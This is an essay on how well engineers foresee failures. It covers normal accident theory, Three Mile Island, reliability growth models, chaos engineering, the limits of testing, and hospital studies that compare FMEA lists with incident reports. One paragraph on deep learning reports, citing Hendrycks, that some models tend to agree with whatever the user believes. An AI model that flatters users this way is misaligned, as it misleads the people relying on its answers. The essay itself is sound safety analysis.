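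Jean Carlson and John Doyle give a more exact reason why some failures are surprising in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They studied mathematical models of systems, such as a forest with firebreaks, tuned to cope with expected disturbances. They found that the tuning made the systems fragile to unexpected disturbances.

In a simplified version, a forest has a western and an eastern half of 1,000 hectares each, and 99% of lightning strikes hit the west. The manager can divide the forest into at most 110 plots, and a fire burns only the plot where it starts. The best plan is to make about 100 small plots in the west and 10 large ones in the east. The average fire then burns 10.9 hectares, compared with 18.2 for an even split of 55 plots in each half. But if the weather changes and 99% of strikes hit the east, the average fire burns 99.1 hectares under the first plan and 18.2 under the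 even split.

The manager made no mistake, given the forecast. The same could happen to a safety team that moves its whole budget to the top few rows of an FMEA. Tuning is still worthwhile when the forecast is good, but a team can't use the model to find out how often the forecast will be wrong.

Some AI researchers apply this view to deep learning systems, which learn from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, cites Gall and Cook and argues that examining the parts of such systems in isolation is not enough. Engineers can read every number inside a model and still not know how it will behave. Some faults, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, became clear only when researchers ran large automated tests. Users also adapt to a model, and its output can end up in the training data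 for later ones. Researchers who take this view recommend using a variety of models, avoiding runaway feedback and not building some systems. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argue that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, which leads to more normal accidents. An important difference from a nuclear plant is that developers can run a model on millions of test cases before releasing it.

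### Vague categories and a test on refineries

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, one of Perrow's most persistent critics, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined and that parts of it seem wrong.

Whether air traffic control's safety record supports Perrow's theory depends on whether the system counts as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's entry lists it as both, but adds that new rules have since loosened the coupling. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few accidents, also classify it as both, and so treat its good record as evidence against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues say it is neither, because controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors. On their reading, the same record supports Perrow. If people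 can reclassify a system after seeing its safety record, no record could count against the theory.

Downer replies that a normal accident is an ideal type, and that hard cases don't make the idea useless. That is a reasonable defence of the concept, but engineers still need a way to tell in advance which systems are at risk.

Frederick Wolf tried to supply one in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which notes that the theory had rarely been tested since 1984. Wolf compared 36 refineries operating between 1992 and 1997. His complexity index estimated the number of states a refinery could be in. At each control point he counted the possible states of each parameter, such as flow or temperature, and he multiplied all the counts together. For example, a unit with three control points, two parameters at each and three states per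 parameter has 3⁶ = 729 states. Two such units together have 729 × 729 = 531,441 states. Wolf rated continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch processes.

Sammarco (2005) reports in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), a study of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, found a statistically significant link (p = .01) between a refinery's reliability and the resources available to it. Wolf treats resources as related to coupling because a refinery with more spare resources has more slack.

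These results suggest that Perrow identified real risk factors, but they are weaker evidence that the accidents were unforeseeable. Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions, so a leak from a pipe known to be corroded would count as much as one caused by an unusual combination of faults. The index also grows with the number of units and control points, so a refinery with a high score tends to be large and have more equipment that can leak. The link with resources fits the rival explanation too, because a refinery that is short of money may neglect its maintenance.

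Sammarco's own experiment comes closer to measuring surprise. He asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They rated the more complex versions less predictable and harder to observe and use. Five of his 15 measures of complexity correlated with these ratings. But the participants were new users, and the experiment did not test whether the system's designers could have foreseen its behaviour.

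### Was Three Mile Island foreseeable?

Hopkins (2001) also disputes Perrow's best example, arguing in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* that management failures explain the accident, especially failures to pass on information.

*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes warnings that preceded the accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back emergency cooling during a similar accident. Their reactor was at only about 9% power, and they found the faulty relief valve before it did any damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wanted to warn other plants, but their memo stalled inside the company. Separately, an engineer at another utility described much of the sequence in a report that reached the regulator 16 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

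Perrow replies that these warnings stand out only in hindsight. American plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the staff who let the memo stall had other safety work that seemed more urgent. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but it doesn't show that the accident was impossible to foresee. An engineer had described the sequence in advance, and the industry failed to pick that forecast out from thousands of other warnings.

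Perrow accepts that most accidents are not system accidents, and thinks ordinary component failures are vastly more frequent. In his view, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all avoidable, and resulted from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Even if he is right that system accidents cannot be foreseen, forecasting could still prevent most other accidents.

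### Protection without complete foresight

Perrow concludes that society should abandon or sharply scale back some systems that could cause a catastrophe, unless engineers can redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues think he is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is backup equipment. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safer one, remove unnecessary connections or make plugs that fit only the right socket. These changes often make a system simpler.

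They also point out that protection doesn't always require a list of causes. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. This works only if the builder has foreseen the outcome. The designers of the 737 had included tear straps as a similar safeguard, but had misjudged the kind of crack the straps would have to stop.

An inevitable accident also matters less if it is likely to take a long time to happen. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident would take longer to happen than the system will operate. Suppose a plant has an unforeseeable accident once in 10,000 years on average. Over a working life of 50 years, the chance of one is about 0.5%, which the plant's owner might accept. But a regulator responsible for 400 such plants should expect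 an accident every 25 years on average.

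## The case for learning from tests and building in margins

Other engineers accept that their list of failures will be incomplete, and rely on tests, repairs and safety margins to deal with what they have missed.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers after they appear, and learning from them. The chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* gives a ban on the sale of certain drugs as an example of anticipation, and an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases as an example of resilience.

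Wildavsky had drawn the same contrast in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that the dangers that might occur are endless compared with those that do. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to one it had missed. It should therefore guard against the most likely or most serious dangers and deal with the rest as they appear. For energy, that meant using several sources, so that trouble with one would leave the others running. Wildavsky also accepted that people could not respond to everything after the fact, and wanted a balance between guarding against dangers in advance and responding to them as they appear.

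The book favours resilience more strongly. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, as the sociologist James Short explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a review of the book. Leaking brake fluid meets both conditions, so a car maker should guard against it in advance. Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", according to which a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a government that rescues every failing company may leave the economy less able to adapt.

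Short thinks Wildavsky gives too much credit to trial and error. Scientists discovered many hazards by studying and monitoring public health, and governments had to support that work before they knew what it would find. Short also objects that the people harmed by an error often aren't the ones who benefit from the trial. Engineers face the same problem, because a failure on a test stand destroys the manufacturer's prototype, but a failure in service may kill a passenger.

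Safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found resilience engineering, which applies similar ideas to hospitals, airlines and other organisations. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods follows Hollnagel in treating resilience as something a system does rather than something it has. Resilience depends partly on noticing early signs of trouble, so this approach still needs some foresight.

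In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), Woods calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. The opposite is "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when something unexpected happens. Suppose 40 casualties reach an emergency department with 20 beds. A brittle department loses track of its patients, while a more extensible one calls in off-duty staff and opens another ward, whether the casualties come from a train crash or a fire. This ability is hard to measure before a real emergency, and doing so usually requires a drill or a test.

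### Reliability growth and the Crow-AMSAA model

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers test it, see it fail and repair it. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) warns that prototypes of complex systems with major new technology "invariably" have serious deficiencies that nobody can foresee early in the design. It says the same of prototypes that merely combine existing systems.

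In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed a pattern in tests of aircraft accessories. Failures came quickly at first and then more slowly, and on logarithmic scales the cumulative count followed a nearly straight line. US Army analysts later turned this pattern into the Crow-AMSAA model, which JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a statistics software manual, still includes. Its formula is

N(t) = λt^β

where N(t) is the expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing, λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate. If β is below 1, they are becoming rarer, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives typical industry results equivalent to a β between 0.4 and 0.7.

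Suppose a team tests a new generator for 1,000 hours, repairs each fault as it appears, and sees 30 failures. The average rate is 0.03 per hour, or one failure every 33 hours. But that average includes failures from faults the team has since repaired. The current rate is the slope of the curve at 1,000 hours, which is β times the average. If β is 0.6, the current rate is 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 per hour, or one failure every 56 hours. On this curve, the generator would have failed seven or eight times in the first 100 hours and about twice in the last 100.

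The team now has a failure rate but hasn't identified any specific failures. The next one could be a fuel leak or a worn bearing, and the team can't tell from the model which it will be or whether anyone will get hurt. An FMEA would list both, but the team couldn't calculate a failure rate from its scores.

The estimate is also rough when there are few failures. NIST works through a test with eight failures in 1,500 hours, an average of one every 188 hours. It estimates that the system was averaging 333 hours between failures by the end of the test. The formula in the Department of Defense handbook gives about 291 hours from the same data, because it lacks NIST's correction for small samples.

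Repairs have limits too. Managers may decide not to fix some failure modes, such as those in parts bought from another company, and a repair rarely removes a failure mode completely. Suppose a system starts with 0.05 failures per hour, and 0.01 of that comes from failure modes nobody will fix. If repairs remove 70% of the other 0.04, even endless testing will only lower the rate to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.022 per hour.

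The handbook also gives a method for estimating the failure rate from failure modes that have not yet appeared in testing. A failure mode is unseen until it causes its first failure, so if new modes are still appearing about once every 275 hours, unseen modes are causing about one failure every 275 hours. In one of the handbook's models, this rate after t hours of testing is the starting rate divided by (1 + bt), where b is fitted to the test data. With a starting rate of 0.04 failures per hour and b = 0.01, the rate falls to 0.0036 after 1,000 hours and 0.0019 after 2,000.

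This comes close to forecasting failures that no analysis lists, but it covers only those that the test conditions can provoke. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat. The system may fail more often in the heat, even though the repairs worked. Laboratory tests can also greatly overstate a system's reliability in the field.

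For these reasons, the National Research Council panel accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking current reliability. It did not support using them to forecast later reliability without thorough validation, which it expected to show that the models fail "past the very near future". In the generator example, extending the curve gives about 15 failures in the next 1,000 hours. This forecast is less trustworthy than the current rate of 0.018 because it depends on the team continuing to find and fix faults in the same pattern.

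### Breaking live systems on purpose

Software companies can keep testing after release because they can often undo a failure within minutes. Netflix did this with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to fix any problems. This is close to Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, since individual servers fail so that engineers can learn how to keep the whole service running without them.

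Netflix's engineers developed the idea into chaos engineering, which treats each deliberate fault as an experiment. The team picks a measure of normal service, such as how many videos customers start each second. It then states a hypothesis, for instance that customers will keep watching if the film recommendation service fails, because they will see a standard list of popular films instead. The team disables recommendations for 1% of customers and compares them with a similar group. If the first group starts 5% fewer videos, the hypothesis was wrong, but the experiment has reduced total video starts by only 0.05%. The team can then stop the experiment and repair the weakness.

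Netflix also rehearsed losing all its servers in one region. In September 2015 a fault in an Amazon database service disrupted many websites that relied on Amazon's data centres in Virginia. Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its rehearsals. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know how Netflix would have done without the rehearsals.

Chaos engineering still relies on prediction, because someone has to choose which faults to introduce, and a fault that nobody thinks of will stay untested. But the team doesn't have to predict what each fault will do. An engineer who switches off the recommendation service may discover that the login page depends on it, which no diagram showed.

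Learning from tests also requires a way to limit the harm a test can do. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the reactor's cooling pumps running in a power cut. The operators could not confine the test's effects to a small part of the reactor.

### Protection against failures nobody has named

A safety factor is extra strength beyond what the expected load requires. Engineers design an airliner's structure to carry one and a half times the greatest load they expect it to meet in service. This margin helps whether the load exceeds their estimate because of an unusual gust, a hard landing or a mistake in the calculations. But engineers still have to estimate the greatest load, and the structure can weaken. A part with a safety factor of 1.5 can no longer carry that load if corrosion removes more than a third of its strength. Extra strength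 also doesn't prevent other kinds of failure, such as a software error that steers a structurally sound aircraft into the ground.

Redundancy gives more protection when the spare works differently from the original. If a plant has one electric cooling pump and one driven by steam, a power cut stops only the electric one. The designer doesn't need to know what might cause the power cut. Both pumps will still fail if they draw from the same tank and it runs empty, or if the designer has misjudged how much water the plant needs. Short points out that Wildavsky's case for backups holds only if the backups fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's programs did not do.

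Defence in depth means placing several barriers one behind another, so that each can contain the failure of the one before. In a typical nuclear plant, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds them. At Three Mile Island, the containment building withstood a hydrogen burn inside it and kept in most of the radioactive material. Its designers had been thinking mainly of a large broken pipe, but it also worked in an accident with quite different causes.

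That is the best argument for this kind of protection, but some unlisted failures can still get through. An earthquake might damage several barriers at once. Radioactive material might bypass the containment building through a pipe, as the *Reactor Safety Study* warned. A barrier can also be missing without anyone noticing, because a plant may run normally without it. At Three Mile Island, the valves on the backup water supply were shut, but this did no harm until the plant needed the water.

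### The limits of testing

Testing cannot show that a system has a very low failure rate, because the tests would take too long. Suppose a system runs for n hours without failing. If it has a constant failure rate of r per hour, the chance of such a run is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour, but the test alone does not support a stronger claim.

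For life-critical systems, engineers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Even with a thousand copies running at once, it would take 342 years. The test conditions would also have to match real service throughout.

Reliability growth doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the common bugs quickly and the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine an earlier experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first bug to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At ten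 inputs a second, finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also show how a long test can mislead a team that relies on spare versions of a program. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only if two fail together. If they fail independently, the system will fail about three times in ten billion hours. But if shared mistakes make two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of showing no such failure. The team could easily conclude that the system was over 300 times as reliable as it really was.

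Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could reach their target in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than real operation.

Testing can verify less demanding targets. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a team needs 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten copies could complete in about four months. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

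A more basic objection is that some failures do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. If a dam collapses, the lessons come too late for the people living below it. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In those cases, engineers need prediction as well as resilience.

### Fleet experience and proven designs

Defenders of learning from experience reply that a product in service keeps producing evidence long after its tests end. Suppose 10,000 airliners share a part and each flies 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 30 million hours. If the part doesn't fail in that year, its failure rate is probably below one in ten million hours, which no test programme could have shown. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would still take a century. But when a part does fail, investigators can look for the cause, and the airlines can correct it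 on every aircraft.

This only works if the aircraft stay much the same, which is why Downer credits the safety of airliners to small changes in proven designs. If 100 aircraft of a completely new design flew 3,000 hours each in their first year without a particular kind of failure, that would show only that its rate was probably below one in 100,000 hours, and passengers would have been exposed to the risk while that evidence was gathered.

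Engineers also have to decide which changes are small, and they can get this wrong, as they did with cracks in the Boeing 737. A slightly different metal or a longer working life may seem unimportant until it causes an accident.

Nuclear power has far fewer machines to learn from. Suppose 400 similar reactors are running, and a regulator wants evidence that each will suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years. At 400 reactor-years of experience per year, the industry would need 750 years without any core damage. Regulators can't wait that long, so they have to rely on PRA for their estimates, whereas airlines can partly check theirs against experience.

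## How many failures had been listed beforehand

The optimists and the pessimists disagree about how many of the failures that occur were already on the team's list. Researchers can check this by counting.

To count how many failures had been predicted, a researcher needs a list of predictions and a separate record of what went wrong. Hospitals often have both, because staff report mistakes even when nobody gets hurt. In four studies, researchers compared a hospital FMEA with such reports and found that the FMEA had listed between 59% and 68% of the reported failures.

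### Four hospital counts

The two British teams that analysed vancomycin and gentamicin each listed 50 failures. Seventeen appeared on both lists, so the teams listed 83 different failures in total (Shebl, 2010, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, doctoral thesis). Shebl and colleagues then searched three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. After they excluded reports about children, dialysis patients and continuous infusions, 22 remained. At least one team had listed 13 of these. Of the nine that neither team had listed, seven were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

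In *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) studied how an American radiotherapy department planned a treatment that uses a few large, precisely aimed doses. The team listed 63 failure modes. They had listed 20 of the 33 near misses (errors that someone caught or that happened to do no harm) in the department's records.

Of the 33 reported failures, 13 (39%) were not on the list. Yang and colleagues put the share missed at 17% because they divide the 13 by 76, the number of different failures on the list and in the records combined. That total includes 43 listed failures that nobody had reported, so a team could lower the percentage by listing more failures that never happen.

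The 38 incidents at the British lung radiotherapy centre occurred over two years, during which it treated 750 patients. Nine of the 13 incidents that had not been listed beforehand were delays or problems with appointment times. Without those nine, the list would have covered 25 of 29 incidents, or 86%, so the result depends heavily on whether a delay counts as a failure.

The largest count comes from a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) linked an existing list of 23 failure modes to a new reporting system. Staff sent in 304 reports over 15 months. Safety officers judged 133 of them relevant to the risk analysis and matched 91 to the list.

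| Study | Failure modes listed | Incidents compared | Already listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 83 | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 91 | 68% |

The numbers are small. With only 22 incidents, the antibiotic teams' true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

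Only the German study tested a true forecast, with a list written before the incidents happened. The antibiotic teams met in 2009, and the reports ran from January 2006 to January 2009. Yang's group and Gilmore and Rowbottom also searched past reports. Some team members may well have known about incidents in their own departments, which should have made coverage higher than a real forecast would achieve, but the teams still missed at least a third of the incidents.

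A different problem probably raised coverage in the German study, though by how much is unclear. The reporting screen showed each listed failure as a button, next to another for creating a new issue. Staff could report a listed failure with less effort than an unlisted one, and may also have been more likely to notice it. When the screen showed too many buttons, some staff skipped them and chose "new issue" even for a listed failure, and a safety officer had to match the report to the list afterwards.

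### Entries that match too much

The table shows higher coverage for shorter lists, the opposite of what we would expect if longer lists were more complete. The hospitals analysed different processes, so this may be a coincidence. But a short list can also score well because its entries are broad.

In the German study, 68 of the 91 matches were to one entry, "organ-at-risk missing, incorrectly labelled or contoured". An organ at risk is a healthy organ that staff outline on the scan so that the plan can spare it. Excluding this entry and its reports lowers coverage from 68% to 35% (23 out of 65). The list covered 17 of the 31 relevant near misses, and this entry accounted for an even larger share of those matches (14 of 17).

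The entry was still useful, because staff were leaving organs out and the hospital responded with better templates, clearer procedures and training. But the team had thought of a smaller share of the ways its process could fail than the 68% coverage might suggest. The reports matched 11 listed failure modes and led the safety officers to add 16 new ones. By that count, the original list had 11 of 27 kinds of failure, or 41%. This figure is approximate, because some of the 16 were possible contributors to an incident and may not have happened.

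Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. One antibiotic team had listed "wrong route of administration", meaning a mistake made when giving the drug. Shebl and colleagues did not match this to the two incidents in which the mistake was in the prescription. A more lenient researcher could have done so, and coverage would have been 15 out of 22. The other team had listed "failure to administer drug at correct time". A very lenient researcher could count never giving the drug as a match for this, and coverage would then be 22 out of 22.

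Gilmore and Rowbottom were strict in a similar case, in which a software fault produced a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver. Their list included "planner produces undeliverable plan", but they counted the fault as a miss because the planner had not caused it. This seems right, since the safeguards they listed for that entry included training, which would not have stopped a software fault. A good test of a match is whether acting on the entry could have prevented the incident.

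The number of failure modes listed for a step is also a poor guide to where incidents will occur. The British team had listed only two for the step at which an oncologist decides to treat a patient and fills in the electronic request form. Seven of the 38 incidents began there, and five of those were mistakes in completing the form. Gilmore and Rowbottom note that anyone who counted failure modes to find the riskiest steps would have missed this one.

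### Were the misses minor?

Missing a third of incidents would matter less if they were all minor. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 near misses absent from their list were significantly less severe than the listed failures (p = 0.02). Gilmore and Rowbottom also describe the failures they missed as low-risk. After studying the incidents, they added four entries to their list, with RPNs of 64, 12, 4 and 2. The first was the failure to take a patient's image, and the other three would only delay treatment.

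*Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract from the American study, reports that three of the 13 misses were rated severe or critical in the department's own incident system. Those three might have hurt someone badly, even if the misses were milder on average. The abstract also places the misses in the middle half of the ranking by RPN, whereas the later paper places them in the lower half.

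Kornek and colleagues found that the 16 added failure modes had much the same risk priority numbers as the original 23 (p = 0.954). If there were no difference between the groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 95% of the time. A comparison of 39 failure modes could miss a moderate difference, but the additions weren't all trivial, since seven of the 16 had a severity of 8 out of 10.

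The highest-scoring addition was a duplicate patient record. If an administrator mistypes a returning patient's date of birth, the software may not find the old record, so the administrator creates a new one. An oncologist could then plan treatment without knowing that the patient had already received radiation. Staff reported this seven times in 15 months, and the safety officers rated every case a near miss because the hospital had no standard way of finding duplicates.

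The studies' results probably differ because the researchers filtered the reports differently. Kornek and colleagues set aside more than half of their reports, mostly because the effects were negligible, and say they could have derived less severe failure modes from them. They also scored each new failure mode by its worst possible outcome, regardless of what happened in the incident. The British team kept reports of delays and appointment problems, which score low on a scale designed around physical harm. A hospital that counts every inconvenience will therefore find that most of its unlisted failures are minor. If it excludes inconveniences, the unlisted failures that remain may look as serious as the ones it had listed.

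The German list covered five of the six adverse events, in which something went wrong that affected the patient's care. Teams may be better at listing serious failures, but six events are too few to tell. None of the four studies included a disaster. The antibiotic incidents caused minor harm at most, and the British radiotherapy incidents caused none, so we can't tell from these counts how often a list includes the rare accidents that matter most.

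### Would another team have listed them?

If the failures on a list depend mainly on the system, two competent teams should produce similar lists. The two antibiotic teams are a good test of this because they worked in parallel on the same process. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes.

The two teams broadly agreed on the steps in the process but not on how those steps could fail. Only 17 of the 83 different failures, about one in five, were on both lists. Shebl reports 17%, dividing instead by the 100 entries on the two lists together. Some of the shared failures match only loosely, because one team sometimes split a failure that the other had listed as a single entry.

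The teams' priorities differed even more. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. The first team's top five were all about prescribing and monitoring, while three of the second team's were about giving the drug. The teams gave different RPNs to all 17 failures that both had listed. For giving a dose at the wrong time, the first team's RPN was 100 and the second team's was 576.

Some of these differences probably reflect who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager and gave laboratory analysis its own step. The second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews.

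A hospital that had used only one team would have missed failures that occurred. Shebl checked 11 of the listed failures against the incident counts. Four were on both teams' lists, five only on the first team's, and two only on the second's.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Here, the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the second team's own list of 50 also covered 34% of all failures, there would be about 147 in total (50 ÷ 0.34). The 83 failures the teams listed between them would then be 56% of the total, and 64 would be on neither list.

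The true total is probably higher. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of, but two teams tend to find the same obvious ones, which makes their searches look more complete than they are. Both teams can also miss the same failures. Neither team listed omitted doses, and a medical consultant who later reviewed their work pointed out that they had also left out checking for allergies.

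Comparisons between hospitals are harder because the equipment and methods vary. Hindmarsh and colleagues collected 579 high-risk failure modes from published radiotherapy analyses and estimated that about 317 of them were distinct. They had hoped to compare results from different studies but found too little overlap. Some of the lack of overlap must be due to differences in the treatments and in how much of their lists the researchers published.

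### Incidents that nobody reported

All four studies relied on staff to report incidents, and staff report very few. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found by reading patients' records. In another study, pharmacists identified 474 errors, thought that 4% deserved a report, and reported one (about 0.2%).

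Low reporting doesn't distort coverage if staff are equally likely to report listed and unlisted failures. Suppose a hospital has 100 of each, so true coverage is 50%. If staff report 10% of both, the records will show ten of each, and coverage will still be 50%. But if they report 10% of the listed failures and 5% of the unlisted ones, the records will show ten and five, and coverage will appear to be 67%.

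Reporting was probably uneven. Physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports in the British radiotherapy study, so an error that only a doctor would notice was unlikely to appear in the records, whether or not the team had listed it. An omitted dose, by contrast, may leave an obvious gap on a drug chart, which could help explain why omitted doses were so prominent in the antibiotic reports. If so, the teams' coverage was better than 59%.

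An alternative is to search for errors systematically. In *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) propose counting failures that staff check for twice, such as once before treatment starts and again during a weekly review. Suppose the first check finds 20 mistakes of one kind, and the second, which is equally thorough, finds five that the first missed. Each check must catch about three-quarters of the mistakes it could find, so there were about 27 in total and both checks missed about two. This method doesn't rely on voluntary reports, but it works only for failures that staff already know to look for, so it can't reveal what is missing from a list.

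### False alarms and prevented failures

The reports did not include 43 of the 63 failures on the American list or 12 of the 23 on the German one. These could be false alarms, but Kornek and colleagues point out that they could also be missing because they are rare, because safeguards worked, or because few failures get reported.

Many of the 12 may not have occurred because they are rare. The German team had expected eight of them to happen at most once a year. Even a failure that happens once a year on average has a 29% chance of not occurring in 15 months. The hospital could be reasonably confident that a failure is rarer than that only after three years without a case, and only if it was sure that staff would have reported one. The team had expected the other four to happen more often, and Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether safeguards had prevented them or staff had not reported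 them.

*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* (Kapur, Goode and colleagues, 2013) describes how a radiotherapy department in New York used FMEA and incident reports to choose six safety measures. The FMEA work also contributed to daily meetings at which doctors, physicists and planners review each patient's prescription and the outlines drawn on the scan before anyone plans the treatment. Staff at these meetings found that 28% of cases needed some change.

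Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues later sorted 1,599 of the department's incident reports using a published list of 46 high-risk failure modes (*Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, 2022). Inaccurate outlines topped that list but accounted for fewer than 15 reports in two years. Riegel and colleagues think the errors were still happening, but staff corrected them at the daily meeting and didn't regard them as incidents. Someone who saw only the reports might have concluded that inaccurate outlines weren't a real problem and cancelled the meetings where staff were correcting them.

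A large number of reports can also mean that a safeguard works. The most common failure in the New York records, with 166 reports, was that nobody had completed a form confirming whether a patient was pregnant. Staff caught 164 of these at or before the planning scan. By contrast, the physicists thought the department had inadequate checks for five of the 46 failure modes, and those five produced only 38 reports in total. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a failure is unless one also knows who was checking for it.

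Preventing listed failures also makes a list look less complete than it was. Suppose 100 failures would have occurred in a year, and the team had listed 80 of them. The hospital adds safeguards that stop 60 of the 80. That leaves 20 listed and 20 unlisted failures, so measured coverage is 50%, although the team had foreseen 80% of the original 100. Measured coverage would be zero if the safeguards had stopped all 80.

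This affects all four hospital counts, because each department already had safeguards against many of the failures on its list. It lowers measured coverage, while broad entries, knowledge of past incidents and the German reporting buttons raise it. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so the true figure could be above or below two-thirds.

One direct way to check whether a team prevented failures is to compare error rates before and after it acts on its list. *The study of medication errors at a teaching hospital*, a doctoral thesis from Curtin University in Australia, did this for a hospital drug system that had been redesigned using FMEA. The reported error rate fell by about a fifth, from 2.1% under the old system to 1.7% under the new one. Such a comparison can show whether acting on the list helped overall, but it can't distinguish the failures that the redesign prevented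 from false alarms.

### Do the hospital results apply to machines?

Comparable counts for machines are hard to find, so the evidence on coverage comes mainly from four hospital studies, three of them in radiotherapy. It would be rash to assume that a team analysing a jet engine would also list about two-thirds of its failures.

An engine team may well do better than the hospital teams. Most of the failures the hospital teams missed involved people forgetting a step, running late or entering the wrong information. A valve can fail in fewer and more familiar ways, and engineers have records of earlier valves. Hospital staff also have to fit the work of listing failures around their patients. The British radiotherapy team met as a group once, and Gilmore and Rowbottom acknowledge that more meetings might have produced a longer list.

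But the hospital incidents were mostly single mistakes, which an FMEA is best at finding. For Three Mile Island, an FMEA that listed all four failures separately would score four out of four if the researcher counted failures, but zero out of one if the researcher counted accidents. For the Aloha accident, a researcher who accepted "fuselage cracks" as a match would record a success, even though the theory behind the entry was wrong.

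The hospital teams did not reliably foresee the few equipment faults in these studies. The manufacturer of the British centre's software called its fault rare and unpredictable. Two of the 16 additions to the German list were also technical. An experimental AI program that outlines tumours could mistake bleeding for cancer, and the system that confirms a patient's identity might refresh too slowly, so that staff could start treating the next patient before it had withdrawn permission to treat the previous one. However, Kornek and colleagues excluded hardware and software faults with negligible effects, so their coverage figure is little evidence of how well teams foresee equipment faults in general.

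Using accident investigations instead would underestimate coverage. The US Chemical Safety Board, for instance, investigates serious accidents at chemical plants, and a researcher could check each one against the plant's own hazard analysis. But those cases would leave out the accidents that a good analysis prevented. Safeguards lower measured coverage in a hospital for the same reason.

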